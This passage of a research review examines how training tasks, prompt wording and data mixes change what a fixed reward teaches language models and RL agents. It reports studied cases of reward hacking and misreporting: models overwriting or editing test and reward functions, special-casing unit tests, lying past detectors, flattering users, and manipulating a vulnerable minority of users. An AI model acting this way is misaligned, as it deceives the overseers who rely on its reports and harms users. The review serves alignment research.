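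The order of training tasks seems to matter less than which tasks are included. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on artificial arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could control. They compared random order with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, using the same checker and number of updates. On problems harder than any in training, no schedule was consistently better than random order. For example, on arithmetic problems with at least 11 steps, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with an easy-to-hard schedule.

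One possible reason is that these models could already solve some of the hardest training problems. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B got 39% of the five-step arithmetic problems right, so it didn't need easier ones to get started. An easy-to-hard schedule might help more if the model began by failing every hard problem. Mordig and colleagues also say order could affect how quickly a model learns, or matter more for larger models and less artificial tasks.

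These results all concern capability, but a filter meant to improve capability could make alignment worse. Suppose an engineer uses GRPO to train a CoinRun agent that already runs to the right every time. The agent always gets the coin on ordinary levels but never gets it on many levels where the coin has been moved. A filter that drops tasks where every attempt earns the same reward would discard both kinds of level, including the ones that could correct the agent's goal. A regret-based adversary would keep the moved-coin levels, because a better policy could get the coin.

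### Sequences of gameable tasks

The tasks in a training sequence can also reward cheating. Researchers reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning on a series of gameable tasks could lead language models to cheat in more serious ways on new tasks. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, a later paper, lists examples that include altering a checklist to look more successful and editing the model's own reward function. The models in the earlier work were "helpful-only", meaning they had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

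This alignment finding differs from the CoinRun result because the reward was wrong on the training tasks. The tasks made those errors easy to exploit, and the habit then spread to tasks the model had not trained on.

Models can also learn to cheat without training on a sequence of gameable tasks. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and smaller versions of both could do so when they could reflect on earlier attempts within a single conversation. Further training on the high-scoring answers this produced may have made GPT-4o mini more likely to cheat, but the model edited its own reward function only very rarely. Removing gameable tasks from training would therefore be sensible, but it wouldn't guarantee honest behaviour.

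### Was the task set at fault?

People who want to judge a reward on its own can reasonably reply that CoinRun's reward was right and its training levels were at fault. Researchers disagree about what to call such failures, but the distinction is still useful. If the reward had been for reaching the end of the level, adding levels with moved coins would only have given the agent more practice at running past them. Because the reward was for getting the coin, moving it in 2% of levels made a large difference. An engineer who has checked that the reward is correct therefore knows to change the levels rather than the reward.

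The engineer must check the reward on levels with moved coins, though, because the right and wrong rewards give the same scores on the original levels. This is easy when the reward is a line of code about a coin, but harder when it is a learned model, which may be least accurate on unusual cases.

Errors in the reward matter more under minimax-regret training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in rare cases. The adversary may then find levels where the agent behaves well but has high regret under the faulty reward, and training on them will push the agent towards whatever behaviour that reward scores highly. An engineer who blames only the task set and adds an adversary could therefore end up with a worse agent.

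It is less clear what to blame when the designers haven't decided what they want. The agent that went to the yellow gem had been trained with rewards for reaching a yellow line. Whether it made a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the original task gave them no reason to choose.

Changing the agent's input can sometimes improve generalisation, even if the reward and the tasks stay the same. In the dish maze, the input represented the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues represented each position once, even random sampling produced fairly good generalisation with few distinguishing levels.

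Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that owns the method, let a CoinRun agent explore, without rewards, 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, roughly "get the coin" and "go to the right". A person then chose between two pictures, one for each function. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Like inverse reward design, the method treats the original rewards as evidence of what the designer wants. It asks a person to choose when that evidence fits more than one goal.

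People can also try to compensate for a narrow task set by changing a correct reward. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adjusting the training reward according to how well the resulting policy scores in separate validation environments. The training reward would then no longer simply describe the task, and the right adjustment would depend on which environments were missing from training. The method still needs information from the validation environments, even though the agent doesn't train in them.

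For some tasks, developers can't correct the goal by changing the training tasks alone. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to judge whether programs are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose that every label in training is right, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in harder programs. "Say whether the program is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" then earn the same reward throughout training. Only the harder programs distinguish the two goals, but if the developers add them with the engineer's labels, the programs with missed faults will be labelled wrongly and training will favour the second goal. The developers would first need a better way to label the programs, so they would have to improve the reward as well as the task set.

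## Do the mix and wording of prompts change what a fixed reward teaches?

In the experiments with coins and cheese, researchers changed the levels that an agent trained on. With a language model, developers can keep the tasks and the reward the same and change only a sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to be honest. The model uses the same parameters for many prompts, so what it learns under one wording affects how it responds to others.

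### Scoring under one prompt, training under another

In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) use a reward with a known flaw, such as failing to detect some lies, and leave the flaw in place. Their method, recontextualisation, has three steps.

1. Add an instruction that discourages the bad behaviour, such as "be honest to the user", and have the model write answers.
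2. Score the answers with the flawed reward as usual.
3. Replace the instruction with a more permissive one, such as "lie to the user", and train the model as if it had written its answers in reply to that.

An honest answer then becomes an example of honesty even when the prompt allows lying, and a dishonest one becomes an example of obedience. The model never gets a reward for lying when asked to be honest.

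They tried this with four flawed rewards.

| Task | What the reward wrongly favoured | Permissive instruction used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat requests that mention how the answer will be graded | Gaming a crude measure, such as length or keywords | Overfit the answer to the grading criteria |
| Short Python problems with three visible tests, one of them wrong | Code written to pass the wrong test | Do anything to pass the tests |
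| Emails, with a detector that catches 70% of lies | Lies that the detector missed | Lie to the user |
| Chat, with a judge that rewards quality and flattery | Flattery | Put user satisfaction first, even if that means flattery |

For each chat request with crude grading, the researchers sampled 50 answers from GPT-4.1-mini and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. This ordinarily made the model game the grading more, but with recontextualisation it did so less. When they used the same prompt to generate answers and to train on them, gaming increased, whether the prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or didn't mention it. An irrelevant instruction in the training step didn't help either. A general invitation to overfit worked better than a description of the particular cheat, so developers may not need to know exactly how a model will exploit their reward.

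Selection may explain why a discouraging prompt wasn't enough by itself. Suppose the prompt lowers the share of answers that game the grading from 10% to 1%. The chance that at least one of 50 answers games it falls only from 99.5% to about 40%, and such an answer will tend to be selected because it gets a high reward.

The evidence from the lie detector is weaker. The reward model learned from scores of 2 for a missed lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a caught lie. With 70% of lies caught, the average lie scores 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so a policy gains by lying only if it learns which lies the detector misses. Recontextualised training produced less deception and more true reward than ordinary training, but Azarbal and colleagues later found that much of the benefit came from a side effect of swapping prompts. An answer written for one prompt can have a very different probability under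 another, so GRPO's clipping discarded many of the updates. Random instructions worked about as well. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the lie detector and lists a task in which models could overwrite the function that checked their code.

Recontextualisation also has drawbacks. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model lied in 6.0% of its answers after recontextualised training and 4.4% after ordinary training, and its true reward was 1.71 instead of 1.90. The difference in lying could be chance, but a developer who already has a good reward has little to gain from recontextualisation. In the flattery experiment, scores on a test of following precise instructions were about two points lower than after ordinary training. Recontextualised training may teach a model that it can ignore instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, for example, the model lied in about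 a quarter of its answers at the start, yet the permissive prompt told it to lie every time.

In the flattery experiment, the effect of training also depended on the topic of the prompt. Ordinary training made the model more sycophantic on questions designed to test for sycophancy, but not on general requests, such as one for baby shower ideas. The researchers think such requests offer no obvious way to flatter anyone.

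### Honest code and a dishonest habit

Reversing the contrast between the prompts can teach a model to cheat, even if every answer it trains on is acceptable. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the same group gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test each. The system prompt told the model to pass all the tests, even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones. The model did so 28% of the time. The researchers filtered out these hacks with an AI judge, then checked by hand, and kept 146 examples whose final code contained no hacks.

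They then fine-tuned the model on the 146 examples with the system prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, it hacked significantly more often than before training. When they instead trained on the same answers and labels with the system prompt kept in, hacking fell.

One possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't seem to express it. This appears to work best between copies of the same model, so the researchers also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. GPT-4o hacked more after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But all of them hacked more than when they were trained on the same examples with the prompt kept, so subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect.

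The more likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before its code. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, where the task was to find the largest of three numbers, the model planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the faulty test, but then wrote correct code. Training on this text without the system prompt teaches the model to think about cheating when nobody has suggested it. Several readers proposed training on the code alone, which would test this explanation directly, but the study doesn't include that experiment.

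Someone who judges rewards alone could fairly criticize the title because the labels weren't perfect. They covered only the code, and a reward that also covered the reasoning might have marked many of the examples down. But this doesn't explain why removing one instruction turned a decrease in hacking into an increase. Turner, who suggested the experiment, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

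The study is small and covers only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. One reader pointed out that discarding hacks from the training data, but not at test time, is itself a distribution shift. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack their rewards today.

### Requesting the bad behaviour

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use permissive prompts with a fixed set of flawed examples. If the examples contain code that works only on the tests provided, the researchers change the training prompts to ask for such code. Developers then use the trained model without that request. In four settings, this made the model learn less of the bad behaviour, with little loss of the ability the developers wanted. Requests that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training were better at keeping the model from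 learning it. A plausible reason is that when the prompt accounts for a bad answer, the model can learn to produce that answer without changing its general habits.

The model has to understand the request. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token and trained a model on documents that described it as marking a setting where unsafe behaviour was allowed. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the system prompt. Tested without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time. A control model fine-tuned with the same prompt and the same advice, but never trained on the documents, gave it 49% of the time, so the difference came from what the models had learned earlier. A request in plain English worked better than the invented token.

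In reinforcement learning, this kind of prompting has been less reliable. *Steering RL Training* gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, programming problems on which it could earn full reward by overwriting the function that tested its code. The model did this 0.09% of the time before training and 79% of the time after 200 training steps. When the researchers trained it with a system prompt that encouraged exploits and then removed the prompt, some runs ended with little hacking and others with almost constant hacking. The wording that gave the most protection also harmed coding performance the most.

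In the same experiments, correcting the reward worked much better. When the researchers penalised hacks identified by a perfect detector, hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained with the loophole closed. Developers rarely have a perfect detector, but if they can identify the bad behaviour fairly well, they should probably fix the reward before rewording the prompts.

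Anthropic has reported a larger benefit, but for a different outcome. It found that such prompts reduced broad misalignment by 75–90% in its own reinforcement learning, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic measured whether learning to hack led to other kinds of misbehaviour, while *Steering RL Training* measured whether the model kept hacking.

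### Is the prompt part of the reward's input?

If an instruction is part of the prompt x, changing the instruction may change the score r(x, y) of an answer y, even though the function r is the same. One could then say that these experiments didn't hold the reward fixed.

Whether this is right depends on what the reward function reads. A reward equal to the number of tests passed ignores the instruction, so r(x, y) = r(x′, y) for any two wordings x and x′, and researchers who reword the prompt haven't changed any scores. But a reward model that checks whether an answer follows instructions would probably give an honest answer a low score if the prompt asked for a lie. Recontextualisation computes the score with the original instruction and trains with the replacement. In effect, it uses a new reward,

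r′(x′, y) = r(x, y),

which gives the honest answer a high score even after a request to lie.

The true reward can also depend on the instruction. Code that special-cases the tests is a bad reply to a request for a general solution, but arguably a good reply to a request to pass the tests by any means. Adding the second request can therefore bring the proxy reward closer to the true reward without changing the proxy. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with SWE-Gym when they made an unfair test fair by adding a missing requirement to the task description.

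People who judge a reward apart from the data can accept all of this, but they then have to say which prompt wordings they mean when they call r good.

A complete list of r's errors still wouldn't predict all the results. Honest code is a good answer whether or not the prompt encourages hacking, so the labels on the 146 final programs were right under both wordings. The two wordings still had opposite effects. When chat requests were graded crudely, a prompt that openly invited gaming should have made the reward fairer, but using it for both writing the answers and training still increased gaming. To predict the outcome, an engineer would also need to know which prompt the model had when it wrote the answers.

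### Bad examples in a mostly good mix

The proportions of different prompts can matter as well as their wording. Much of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without a reward function, so the evidence applies to rewards only by analogy. An example answer is a little like an answer that always gets a high score, but the model doesn't try out its own answers or learn from low scores.

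Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which an assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. Models fine-tuned on this data alone often become misaligned in much broader ways, such as giving dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned models on mixes of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions, then asked them open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. They asked each question with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

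| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, coding-style prompt | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The figures are the shares of misaligned answers. An engineer who asked only the plain questions would have found almost nothing wrong, even with nine insecure examples for every good one.

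For GPT-4o, misalignment under the coding-style prompt hardly changed as the share of insecure code rose from 20% to 90%. This resembles the RLHF derivation, in which the share of each prompt has no effect if the policy can treat every prompt separately. A model that can distinguish coding prompts from chat can learn bad behaviour for one and good behaviour for the other, so adding good chat examples does little to correct its behaviour on code. The resemblance is only partial, because GPT-4.1's misalignment figure rose by 12 points and the bad behaviour under the coding-style prompt went well beyond insecure code.

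The cue can be a topic instead of a format. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

With the coding-style prompt, training on good data afterwards led to far fewer misaligned answers than mixing did. GPT-4o, initially trained only on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with that prompt after training on 10,000 further examples of helpful conversation. This was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

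The instructions used for inoculation can become cues too. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues report that models inoculated against insecure code seemed aligned by default but misbehaved when told "You are evil" and, to some extent, when told that they write insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even a system prompt calling the model "maximally truth-seeking" could trigger misbehavior. They had trained the model with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant, so it may have learned to misbehave after any statement about its character.

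Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, often with reasoning, and both features seem to weaken these cues. After GPT-4.1 was trained on another model's deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of other questions when the inoculation prompt was present. The rate was 11.6% after training on its own deliberately wrong answers. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning. The problem may therefore be smaller in reinforcement learning, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this.

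### Accidental patterns in training data

Developers can create such cues without using any harmful data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. About 250 examples taught it to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The examples were labelled correctly, but they all used the same form of question, and the model learned to reject true claims in that form as well. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he didn't. When the researchers added examples of true claims to the training data, models made this mistake less often and still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

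Later training with a correct reward doesn't necessarily remove these habits. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets contained many prompts in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and many answers that used a Python maths library. The model couldn't run Python, so it sometimes made up the library's output. Rewriting test questions in LaTeX, without changing the maths, made the model use the library 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. Both effects persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct maths answers. Murray and colleagues compared several such habits before and after the later training stages. Some grew stronger and others weaker, but they generally didn't disappear.

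In an earlier study, from 2024, Williams and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would give high ratings to manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users would do this, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. An average over all users would hide most of this manipulation. As with the Python strings, the models needed only enough information in the prompt to tell the two groups apart.

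### When the wording made little difference

Other experiments with reinforcement learning suggest that wording often has little effect. The UK AI Security Institute used open models to repeat Anthropic's work on reward hacking and tried six system prompts, ranging from a request to hack to an instruction not to. The model learned to hack with all six, soonest when the prompt asked for it. Broad misalignment was, if anything, slightly higher with the prompts that permitted hacking, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. But the misalignment rates were low and uncertain, so this is weak evidence against Anthropic's result.

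In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two larger open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Both became frequent reward hackers, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither showed more broad misalignment than before training on tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar behaviour. Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so the results with insecure code may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced more misalignment.

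They also tried to cause misalignment through the prompt. Partway through training, they added a system prompt that called reward hacking terrible and evil and told the model never to do it. They expected that learning to disobey this instruction might make the model more misaligned in general. Hacking fell briefly, then rose again, and results on the misalignment tests hardly changed. In the transcripts they read, the model never mentioned the instruction.

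The reward still favoured hacking, so the model learned to ignore an instruction that reduced its score. Recontextualisation could fail in a similar way over a long training run. If a model learns to hack even when told not to, the discouraging prompt will no longer produce the honest answers that the method depends on. Azarbal and colleagues raise this possibility but haven't observed it. Their lie-detector experiment lasted about 300 steps, and their flattery experiment had three rounds of training.
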